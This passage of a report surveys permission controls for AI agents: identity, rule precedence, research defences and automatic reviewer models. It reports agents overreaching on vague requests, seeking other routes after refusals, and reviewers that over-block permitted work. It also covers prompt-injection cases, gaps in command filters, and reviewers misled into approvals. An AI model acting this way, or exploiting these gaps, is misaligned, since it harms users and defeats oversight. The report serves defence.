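D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0, and F rises from 1 to 2 with their sensitivity. Resources in different departments have only the company in common, so their distance is between 0.5 and 1. Resources that share a department but no smaller unit have a distance between 0.125 and 0.25. The support agent writes tickets that the coding agent reads, so the method links the two if the largest distance between anything the support agent can write and anything the coding agent can read reaches a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would pick out links across departments. Agents that can message each other directly count as able to influence each other. The security team then treats each agent as if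 it also had the rights of every agent it can influence, directly or through other agents.

This shows only what could combine, and Parisel's only demonstration uses an illustrative company. If many agents read the same chat channel, it might flag too many links for anyone to review. For a handful of agents, an administrator can do the basic check by hand by listing what each agent writes and which others read it. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, count limits on aggregation among the main unsolved problems.

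### Whose identity the agent uses

An agent can use its user's identity or have one of its own. Sharing the user's identity requires little set-up, and the agent cannot open anything that the user cannot. But the agent then receives all the user's rights, even for a small task. The service's log also attributes the agent's actions to the user, which NIST regards as a particular problem in finance and health care, where an organisation may have to prove who made a transaction.

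If an agent has its own identity, an administrator can give it fewer rights than its user has, find its actions in the log and shut it off without locking the user out. Anthropic points out that when a hidden instruction has made an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. Investigators can use the separate identity to see which agent made the call, although it does not make the call look suspicious.

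An agent with its own login can expose restricted data when several people share it. Suppose a company's agent can read salaries because the payroll staff need it to. An employee from another department asks it what a colleague earns, and the payroll system returns the salary because the agent's login is valid. Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when it uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. The payroll system can prevent this if it receives the employee's identity along with the agent's and allows only what both may do.

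NIST recommends giving agents their own identifiers, credentials and rights, bound to the person or system that operates them. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes that each identity also be short-lived. Anthropic leaves the question open but suggests the answer may be "a blend of the two". For an agent that serves many people, the combination is better. For one person's coding agent, a narrow token issued by that person provides much of the benefit with less administration, as long as the agent cannot also find the person's main login.

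NIST has not yet published a guideline specifically for agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a possible project on 5 February and was open for comment until 2 April. NIST asked, among other things, whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens on 15 September, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October as the second post in its series on agents.

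In November, NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI). NIST had published a summary of the responses but still had to write a draft project description. In the meantime, organisations can limit what their access tokens allow, because OAuth 2.0 already supports this. OAuth 2.0 is an established standard that lets a user give a program limited access without sharing a password.

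## Writing rules for what runs, what asks and what is refused

A token that lets an agent push changes to a git server usually lets it delete branches there too, because both need write access. The harness can treat the two differently by comparing each tool call with rules that the user or an administrator has written.

An allow rule lets matching calls run without a prompt. An ask rule makes the harness prompt the user, and a deny rule makes it refuse the call. If no rule matches, the permission mode determines what happens.

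### Which rule wins

One call can match several rules. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. According to Anthropic, a more specific rule gets no priority, so a deny rule that covers every command for Amazon's cloud service also blocks a harmless listing command that a narrower allow rule permits. A user who wants to forbid everything except one command therefore cannot combine a broad deny rule with a narrow allow rule. They can come close by allowing that command and choosing "Don't ask" mode, which refuses anything that would otherwise need a prompt.

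Codex works similarly. OpenAI's *Rules* lists three decisions for commands that Codex would run outside the sandbox (allow, prompt and forbidden), and the strictest matching one applies. Docker's agent software, according to its documentation, checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules. Suppose a team writes one rule to ask about every push and another to allow pushes to a test branch. Claude Code and Codex would prompt before a push to that branch, while Docker's software would run it. Someone who copies a rule set from one product to another could lose a prompt without noticing.

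In Claude Code, a company, a user and a project can each have their own rules, and an allow rule at one level cannot override a deny rule at another. A project's shared allow rules take effect only after the user accepts the project's folder as trusted, since a stranger may have written them. Its deny and ask rules apply without this step because they can only restrict the agent.

A deny rule restricts the model, but it may not restrict other software the user has added. Users can install extensions called mods, some of which can approve tool calls. On a personal account without centrally managed settings, such a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses.

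### Rules and spoken limits

A user can also set a limit by typing "don't push until I've reviewed this". In auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer treats this as a reason to block pushes, even if the agent decides the condition has been met. But the limit exists only in the conversation, which the reviewer reads at each check, so compaction can remove it, as it removed Summer Yue's instruction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a hard guarantee. Claude Code reads that rule from a settings file, which compaction does not affect, and applies it in every mode, including bypass.

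A typed instruction such as "Don't publish anything" applies by meaning, so it could cover a push, an upload and a public comment, while a deny rule covers only the forms its author thought of. It makes sense to use a rule for actions that take a predictable form and a typed instruction for the rest.

### A rule set for a coding project

Suppose a programmer uses Claude Code in Manual mode on a web project with the rules below. The "Bash" tool runs shell commands, the program npm runs a project's scripts, and an asterisk stands for any text.

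| Decision | Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | `Bash(npm test *)` | Run the project's tests |
| Allow | `Bash(git commit *)` | Record changes on this machine |
| Ask | `Bash(git push *)` | Confirm anything sent to the server |
| Deny | `Bash(git push *--delete*)` | Protect branches on the server |
| Deny | `Read(.env)` | Keep the agent out of the file with the project's passwords |

Three commands show how the rules combine:

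1. `npm test` matches no deny or ask rule. It matches the first allow rule, so it runs without a prompt.
2. `git commit -m "Fix login" && git push` joins two commands. Claude Code splits the line and checks each part. The commit matches an allow rule, but the push matches the ask rule, so the user gets a prompt before either part runs.
3. `git push origin --delete old-login` matches both the ask rule and a deny rule. Claude Code checks deny rules first, so it refuses the command without asking.

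The programmer could have used an ask rule for deletion as well, but Yan's participants approved most of the overreaching actions that their own ask rules prompted them about. To delete the branch under a deny rule, the programmer has to do it personally or change the rule.

Git accepts other ways of writing the same deletion, which the deny rule would miss. Most of them still begin with "git push" and match the ask rule, so the user gets a prompt. Without the ask rule, they would run unprompted in bypass mode. A broad ask rule behind a narrow deny rule is a simple way to catch some of what the deny rule misses, although branch protection on the server is much stronger than either rule.

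Claude Code also interprets its rules cautiously. An allow rule approves a joined command only if every part is allowed or read-only, whereas a deny or ask rule applies if any part matches. If a path is a link to another file, an allow rule must match both the link and its target, but a deny rule applies if it matches either. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user if it cannot fully parse a command or if the command is longer than 10,000 characters.

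OpenAI's Codex compares the beginning of a command, word by word, with the pattern in each rule. It splits simple chains of commands into parts, but treats a script with variables, wildcards or redirected output as a single command. An allow rule for one part of such a script therefore cannot approve the whole script, but a forbidden rule for one part does not match it either. Rule writers can attach examples of commands that should and should not match. Codex checks these examples when it loads the rules, which can reveal a badly written rule before it takes effect.

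### Why filters on command text fail

A shell rule checks the text of a command, but the harm comes from what the command does. Zhong and colleagues attribute 52 of their 290 reports at least partly to filters that could not recognise a command's effect. Some of these may also be among the 77 reports mentioned earlier, in which the shell bypassed rules for the built-in tools. Altogether, 147 of the 290 involved a failure of the harness's tool policies, command filters or sandbox.

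Many commands can have the same effect. An operating system comes with several programs that can delete a file, and almost every programming language can do so too. Someone who tries to forbid deletion by listing commands would have to find them all and update the list whenever new software is installed.

A single command can also have many effects. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that builds a project containing a malicious library, whose build script reads the user's remote login key and changes the shell's settings. An approval prompt would show only an ordinary build command. The example rule set has the same weakness, since `npm test` runs whatever the tests contain, and the agent may have just written them. The deny rule for the password file covers Claude Code's own file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises as opening the file, but not a test that opens the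 file itself. Only a sandbox that blocks access to the file would prevent that.

Longer rule lists do not solve the problem. Zhong and colleagues counted about 150 default rules in Claude Code, 122 in VS Code Copilot, 120 in Codex, 75 in Gemini CLI and ten in OpenCode. The VS Code Copilot rules take up 5,600 lines of code. Anthropic says its own ask and deny rules cover the form of a command that Claude usually produces and are not a security boundary around the program.

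These rules are still useful because honest mistakes usually take a common form. But an agent that looks for another route after a refusal, or follows an attacker's instructions, may well use a form that no rule anticipates. The effect of a missed match depends on the permission mode. If an allow rule fails to match in Manual mode, the user sees an unnecessary prompt, but if a deny rule fails to match in bypass mode, the command runs. Allow rules with a strict default therefore fail more safely than deny rules with a permissive one.

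### Programmable rules: Progent

An email tool is easier to control than a shell because its calls have separate fields for the recipient, subject and text. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes rules that use these fields. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments, such as a fixed recipient. It can also specify whether a blocked call stops the agent, goes to the user for a decision, or returns an error message and lets the agent continue. Progent checks forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that matches neither.

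A language model writes the rules for each task and updates them as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice:

1. From the request alone, the model writes a rule that allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail in the user's Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. These add permissions, so they need approval.
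3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model restricts posting to that name. This only removes permissions, so it takes effect at once.
4. One of the recent emails hides an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model into proposing a rule for sending mail, the new rule needs approval. Without it, Progent blocks the message.

Progent distinguishes additions from removals mathematically. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that the rules P allow. New rules P′ take effect automatically only if

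A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that every call they allow was already allowed. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, searches for a call that breaks this condition. No language model takes part in the comparison, so hidden text cannot influence it. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only shrink.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections in banking, chat, travel and office tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without protection and 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents using Progent still completed about as many legitimate tasks as without it. Newer models start from a lower attack success rate, so there is less room for improvement. For Claude Sonnet 4, the AgentDojo rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

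These results show that the model usually wrote sensible rules. Its first rules, without any updates, already reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. The results provide little evidence about the solver's guarantee, because the main tests automatically approved every request for more permissions. When a person reviewed the first rules and every addition, no attack succeeded.

Only 6% of updates added permissions, so the reviewer has few decisions to make, but some of them are hard. In the example, the legitimate addition and the attacker's both come from the text of an email. The paid testers who approved most of Anthropic's dangerous commands might well have approved both.

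*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make mistakes when writing such rules. It also warned in March 2026 that hostile tool results could lead Progent to loosen them. Progent's May 2026 version requires approval for any loosening, but this does not help if the first rules are too broad. Progent also cannot stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product.

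### The smallest set of rights: MiniScope

Progent relies on a language model to judge which permissions a task needs. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, calculate this instead. Services that use OAuth publish a list of scopes and the operations each scope permits. When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope selects scopes so as to minimise

Σ cost(v) · x(v),

where x(v) is 1 if it selects scope v and 0 if it does not. Every operation in the plan must have at least one selected scope that permits it. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits. This is an integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that software solves quickly at this size.

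MiniScope needs an optimiser because choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately can grant too much. Suppose a task needs operations A and B. The narrowest scope for A permits four operations, the narrowest for B permits five others, and a third scope permits seven, including both A and B. Combining the two narrowest scopes would grant nine operations, while the third scope alone would grant seven. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorised through different branches of the scope hierarchy.

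If the agent lacks the scopes it needs, MiniScope prompts the user to grant them either once, for the session, or permanently. It keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and blocks any call outside the granted scopes.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope in December 2025 on invented requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. It added 1–6% to the running time. When they asked language models to choose the scopes instead, commercial models found the smallest set in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%.

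They also compared the scopes that ChatGPT and Claude requested for their connections to other services with the scopes the available tools needed. Six of the nine connections had more rights than necessary. ChatGPT's Gmail connection could perform 50 operations when its tools needed only 32, and the extra rights let it change and delete mail even though OpenAI presented the connection as read-only. An administrator can make the same comparison by hand before approving a connection.

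In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope still needed user confirmation for between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Its scopes are also coarse. Permission to send Slack messages usually covers every recipient, so MiniScope would not stop a hidden instruction that changes only the recipient. Because the agent writes the plan, the plan itself may be harmful, and the smallest set of rights for it would still allow the harm if the user approves.

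*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (October 2026) reported that a task often has more than one smallest set of permissions. This was true of 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's mail, calendars and files, compared with 3.2% for Google's services. The competing sets always authorised different operations. A solver that counts operations will still pick one, but it treats reading a calendar and deleting a mailbox as equal. Microsoft's sensitivity scale gives the same level to a permission that reaches 11 endpoints (addresses for operations) and one that reaches 355, so it does not settle the choice either, and someone still has to decide which operations matter most.

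### Tracking where data came from: CaMeL and FIDES

An agent that may send email should still not take the recipient's address from a stranger's message. Scopes and ordinary permission rules don't record where a value came from. Information-flow control tracks this by labeling data, and it checks the labels before a sensitive action.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the first model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A separate program, the interpreter, carries out the plan. When a step requires reading an email or web page, the interpreter passes the text to the second model, which extracts the needed value but cannot call any tools. Instructions hidden in the text cannot reach the first model, so they cannot add steps to the plan.

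They might still corrupt a value that the plan uses, such as the recipient's address. The interpreter therefore labels every value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks the call, its arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

In Hossain and colleagues' invoice case, the raw rows could carry a label that limits them to the finance department. The interpreter could then refuse to send them to the auditor, whatever file they were in. But the totals meant for the auditor would normally inherit the same label. Somebody would have to write an exception that releases the totals, and an error in it could leak the rows.

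*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. Shi and colleagues, however, write that CaMeL reduces the agent's usefulness. The effect on usefulness probably depends on the task. Alice's list of tasks, for example, is awkward for CaMeL because the planning model cannot see the email and so cannot plan the steps requested in it. CaMeL is better suited to requests that state all the steps in advance.

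Later work has focused on the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argued that plans written in Python are hard to analyse before they run and proposed a purpose-built language. In September 2026, *CaMeLoT* added temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan in advance.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which uses simpler labels. FIDES marks each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, then tracks those labels as the agent works. A policy might then block a payment that depends on untrusted content, or an outgoing message that contains private data. The paper uses a formal model of agents to identify which security properties this kind of tracking can enforce, and the design of FIDES draws on that analysis. Waghmare and Sufi's rule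 about sending data after reading is a rough version of the same idea that keeps one record for the whole session instead of labelling each value.

Microsoft (2026) has since added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Developers can try it without building a new agent, but they still have to label their data sources correctly. If someone labels a public comment page as trusted, FIDES will apply the policy for trusted data to the comments.

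### What the approaches cost

| Approach | Set-up effort | Work it blocks | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness rules | Minutes for a short list, then upkeep as commands change | Little in Manual mode, but everything unforeseen in "Don't ask" mode | High, because users can change rules during a session |
| Progent | A small change to the agent's code, or a proxy that cannot cover its built-in tools | Calls outside the current rules until someone approves more | Permissions can change during the task |
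| MiniScope | A map of each service's operations and scopes, which it takes from public documentation | Calls outside the granted scopes | Any task the scopes cover, but no limits on particular recipients or files |
| CaMeL | An agent built around the interpreter, plus policies in Python | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads, and uses of data that the policies did not foresee | Low once the plan exists |
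| FIDES | Labels for every data source and policies for sensitive tools | Sensitive actions that depend on untrusted content | The agent can react to what it reads, but its later options narrow |

None of the four research approaches solves the shell problem. Progent can check a shell call's arguments, but the only important argument is the text of the command, so it also has to match text. MiniScope needs published scopes, and a shell has none. CaMeL and FIDES can follow data into a command, but they cannot track what the program does with it. A short rule set with a sandbox is therefore the better choice for a coding agent today. Information-flow control is more useful for an office agent that reads strangers' messages and can send private data, because most of its actions go through tools with separate fields.

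### How 21 systems and five products compare

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 research systems that let individual users influence an agent's permissions, and finds three recurring aims. Twelve systems try to keep the user's effort low, for example by accepting rules in ordinary language. Eleven express their rules in a formal notation, and twelve enforce their rules deterministically, meaning that no language model decides whether a call breaks a rule.

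The survey concludes that no system fully achieves all three aims of formal notation, deterministic enforcement and low effort. Five of the low-effort systems also enforce their rules deterministically and two use a formal notation, but none does both. The survey classes Progent and MiniScope as formal and deterministic but not low-effort, which seems a little harsh on Progent's current version, in which a model writes the task rules. The survey's lists also place FORGE under all three aims, so its conclusion depends on what counts as fully achieving them. It names AC4A and PRUDENTIA as the closest, but AC4A lacks a concrete formal notation, and PRUDENTIA, which builds on FIDES, prompts the user too often.

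None of the 21 systems comes with a proof that its enforcement code works correctly. Michael and Roesner argue that such a proof would be worth the effort because the enforcement code is a small part of an agent.

In late May and early June 2026 they also tried five commercial products: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. The products tended either to ask the user constantly or to let a model decide with little explanation. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting and offered no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode works through a remote browser, for which the researchers found no permission settings, and it opened Gmail without asking.

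Claude's chat product created an email draft without asking, despite having a "Needs approval" setting. The browser's log showed that the product had marked the call as needing no approval. Codex was clearer. Its automatic reviewer was off by default, and users who turned it on could switch it off again, but only for all tools at once. These products' code is not public and changes often, so the findings may not apply to the current versions.

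The products did better than most of the research systems at letting users change or withdraw a permission later, which only six of the 21 research systems clearly allowed. In Cowork, however, although new sessions started without old permissions, a reopened session still had its earlier folder access, and the researchers found no way to revoke it within the app. Before relying on a permission setting, a user should withdraw a permission and check that the agent has lost the access.

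## Letting a second model approve actions

A rule can match a deletion command, but it cannot determine whether the user asked for the deletion. A person can, but people who answer many permission prompts tend to approve them out of habit. Several coding products therefore offer an automatic reviewer, a second model that compares a proposed action with the user's request and allows or blocks it in the user's place. The reviewer's miss rate is the share of unauthorised actions it allows, and its false-block rate is the share of authorised actions it blocks.

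### How auto mode decides

Anthropic documents the order in which Claude Code's auto mode checks a tool call. The first step that settles the matter ends the process.

1. The harness compares the call with the deny, ask and allow rules. A matching rule normally decides.
2. Read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder go ahead, except for changes to a list of protected files.
3. Everything else, mainly shell commands and calls to outside services, goes to the reviewer, which is Claude Sonnet 5 by default. It first acts as a fast filter. It answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to block if in doubt.
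4. If the filter flags the call, the same model reads the same text again and reasons before it decides.

In Anthropic's launch test, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the reasoning stage cut that to about 0.4%, but raised the miss rate on real cases of overreach from 6.6% to 17%. The reasoning stage reviews only the actions that the filter has flagged, so it can release a dangerous action but can never catch one that the filter let through.

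The reviewer's instructions rank its rules by strictness. Anthropic calls the strictest ones hard denials, and they apply whatever the user says. The built-in one forbids sending private data to outsiders. Softer rules cover actions such as a force-push, which overwrites history on a git server. An exception in the settings or an explicit request such as "force-push this branch" can override these rules, but a vague request such as "clean up the repo" cannot. Anthropic says auto mode would block the branch deletion from its incident log because that request was also vague.

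### What the reviewer does not see

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations because the reviewer could accept claims in them, such as that a branch is certainly the agent's own or that the user implicitly agreed earlier. It also removes tool results, so any text an attacker has put in them cannot influence the reviewer.

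Anthropic argues that the reviewer rarely needs this material. If a file contains an instruction to post the project's passwords to a web address, the command that posts them conflicts with the user's request, whatever prompted it. In the company's tests of other combinations, showing the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overreach. The reviewer had the lowest miss rate when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

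The agent itself still reads the tool results, so a separate scanner checks them for injected instructions and adds a warning if it finds any.

Removing the results means that if an agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer cannot check where the agent got that ID or whose job it is. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for resistance to injection, but makes an exception for unsaved work. Before a command that could discard uncommitted changes, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and shows the reviewer the result.

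Sub-agents need extra checks because the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's message, so any task would look to the reviewer as if the user had authorised it. The reviewer therefore examines the task before the sub-agent starts, then each action, and finally the whole record. A problem found at the end only adds a warning to the sub-agent's report, since the actions have already happened.

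### After a block

When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude usually receives the name of the rule the action broke and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code prompts the user again. In a scripted run with no user to prompt, the action is not executed and Claude continues. Claude Code also blocks the action if the reviewer returns no usable verdict.

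A user can lift many blocks by sending a message that names the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the branch a force-push would overwrite. The approval normally covers one action.

*Ajar* (2026), a comparison of agent defences, reports that auto mode allowed every call in a check where the user's own message contained the instruction to make the call. That is sensible if the user wrote the message, but an attacker who persuades someone to paste a prompt gets the same authority, as in Anthropic's internal exercise with the cloud credentials.

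### How Codex's Auto-review differs

Codex's reviewer examines only actions that already need approval, mainly requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's examples include reaching a blocked network address, writing outside the permitted folders and opening a new website.

The reviewer is itself a Codex agent and sees more than Claude Code's reviewer does. It reads the visible messages and tool results of the agent it reviews, but not that agent's hidden reasoning, and it can run read-only checks. It could therefore look up who owns a job, but text planted in a tool result can also reach it.

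After a denial, the agent receives the reviewer's reasons and must find a materially safer approach or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end the turn. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse it again if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

Claude Code and Codex leave different actions unreviewed. Claude Code's reviewer checks a shell command that deletes project files unless a rule already allows or blocks it, but Codex's reviewer does not, because the sandbox allows the command. Neither reviews an ordinary edit in the project folder. Claude Code users can have nearly all shell commands reviewed in auto mode by turning on a setting that suspends every allow rule for them, though this adds some delay.

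### The makers' figures

Anthropic measured a false-block rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 real cases of overreach that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) as consent to a force-push, which the user had not mentioned.

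Anthropic also tested the reviewer on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and it missed 5.7%. Later, Apollo Research, a safety company, planted synthetic attacks in real coding sessions. Anthropic used some to improve the reviewer, and Apollo then tested it again on others that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, according to Trębacz and colleagues. It caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run remote code, expose secrets or upload data. That figure drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, partly because the reviewer rated some of those as not serious enough to block. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved. It therefore rarely interrupts work, but since users approve nearly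 everything, their approval is weak evidence that the reviewer was right.

Both companies warn against relying on the reviewer alone. Testers at OpenAI found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### The AmPermBench tests

Independent researchers have tested these reviewers on requests with a clear goal but unclear limits. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old branches. When the researchers ran it on Claude Code in April, 81.0% of the actions that should have been blocked went through. The reviewer never checked 36.8% of all changes, because the agent made them by editing project files. Among the actions it did check, the reviewer allowed 70.3% of those it should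 have blocked and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed.

In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tasks on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. For each task, a reference answer defines which objects the agent may change, and an action that affects any other object is out of scope.

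| Product | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The reviewers barely distinguished out-of-scope actions from authorised ones. Claude Code's reviewer blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of authorised ones. The other two blocked a larger share of authorised actions than of out-of-scope ones. None of these differences was statistically significant, so on these tasks a block was weak evidence that an action was out of scope.

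Yang and colleagues then looked for the rule that each out-of-scope action had broken. For 132 of the 143 actions, the rule appeared in neither the user's request nor any earlier tool output. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete stale experiment artifacts (stored output files) for a range of tickets. The reference answer allowed deleting only the user's own artifacts, but the request did not mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's artifact, and the reviewer approved it.

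Whether this is the reviewer's mistake depends on what a vague request authorises. Under the strict standard in Anthropic's launch post, anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so the reviewer should have blocked most of these actions and left the choice to the user. But the authorised actions came from equally vague requests, and without the missing rule a reviewer has little basis for telling the two kinds apart. Making the reviewer stricter or more lenient would affect both kinds, reducing one type of error while increasing the other.

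Auto mode may also make vague requests riskier, because it encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask questions. Agents already tend to guess. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 2,208 versions of 69 operations tasks, with approval prompts turned off. In 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed the wrong object or did more than the task needed.

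### Why the figures cannot be ranked

| Test | Actions the reviewer should have blocked | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at launch | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | 0.4% of real actions |
| Trębacz and colleagues, Codex | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | 0.9% of real requests that users had approved |
| Ji and colleagues, Claude Code | Out-of-scope actions on AmPermBench | 81.0%, or 70.3% of those reviewed | 31.9% of those reviewed |
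| Yang and colleagues, three products | Out-of-scope actions on AmPermBench | 54–93% | 10–37% |

The figures in this table were measured on different kinds of actions, so the table is not evidence that the makers' figures are false or that OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's. The makers counted misses on actions that someone had recognised as dangerous or designed to be dangerous. AmPermBench uses requests that deliberately leave the limits open, and most of its out-of-scope actions break a limit that nobody stated. Ji and colleagues also attribute the gap between their figure and Anthropic's to different workloads.

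The three products in the November test cannot be ranked either, because each reviewer judged the actions of its own agent. Yang and colleagues also made Codex seek approval for changes inside its sandbox, which it normally allows without review. The samples are small, and results vary between runs. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three rounds.

For someone choosing a set-up, the wording of requests is probably a better guide than the product's name. In the original runs, agents almost never proposed an out-of-scope action when the request named its target, but between 31% and 75% of requests that gave only a range of tickets produced one. A user who names every target can therefore expect results closer to the makers' figures, while one who writes "clean up the old ones" should expect results closer to those in AmPermBench.

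### Stronger reviewers

Trębacz and colleagues report that, in OpenAI's own tests, more powerful models were better at judging risk and the user's intentions. Yang and colleagues found no reliable improvement when they sent the recorded actions to a stronger model from each product's maker. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35.

Claude Code's misses fell from ten of 24 to one with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because the model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. In another set of tasks, false blocks rose from 23 to 134 of 224 authorised actions.

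Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, show how easily such a failure can pass for caution. They gave reviewers the same operation, such as a refund, with valid permission in some cases and without it in others. In one run, a small reviewer stopped all 80 forbidden operations, which would be a perfect score on a test that counts only blocked attacks. But it had correctly denied only 22 of them, and for the other 58 it produced answers that the software could not read. It also let through just ten of the 80 permitted operations.

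Requiring a second model's approval can also block permitted requests. On 1,215 requests with published access policies, one model wrongly approved a single request and correctly approved 757 of the 767 permitted ones. When Jing and colleagues required a second model to agree, they eliminated the wrong approval but also lost 171 correct ones. The first model's results show that a reviewer can apply permissions accurately when it has the policy and the facts.

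### Scope statements

A scope statement is a sentence in the request specifying which objects the agent may change. Yang and colleagues wrote these statements from the reference answers, naming the permitted environment, owner and software component. They then had each product's reviewer judge the recorded actions again.

| Product | Misses without the statement | Misses with it | False blocks without it | False blocks with it |
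|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell. Making a reviewer stricter or more lenient would not have reduced both. The statement gave the reviewers information they had lacked.

Scope statements helped the agents even more. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on the three products with scope statements, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. Claude Code reached the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%, and Codex in 99%, up from 34%. Qwen Code reached it in only 49%, partly because the harness blocked its repeated attempts to write to a memory file.

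Tool outputs helped reviewers only when they also had a scope statement. In a common procedure with several reviewer models, the miss rate was 58% on the original requests and 62% when the reviewers also saw tool outputs. Adding a scope statement reduced it to 9%, and adding tool outputs as well reduced it to 2%. The outputs mattered most for cancelling jobs by number. With only the scope statement, reviewers missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations because the command did not show whose job it was, and adding the outputs reduced that to 4%. Claude Code hides tool results from its reviewer, which makes such misses more likely.

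Codex's reviewer rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. Its remaining misses were often actions that it rated as poorly authorised but not risky enough to block. In one run with scope statements, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of those that it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk, usually because it judged the effect to be small or reversible. A user who writes "only my own jobs" probably means it as a limit, even if someone could restart a colleague's cancelled job.

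Standing rules benefit from the same precision. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested models that return probabilities instead of text on 2,643 tool calls. The rules covered actions such as permanently deleting data. Adding examples of what each rule did and did not cover improved detection in all 23 models compared. In one model, the detection rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. Beno develops a product of this kind and the tool calls were synthetic, but the result agrees with that of Yang and colleagues.

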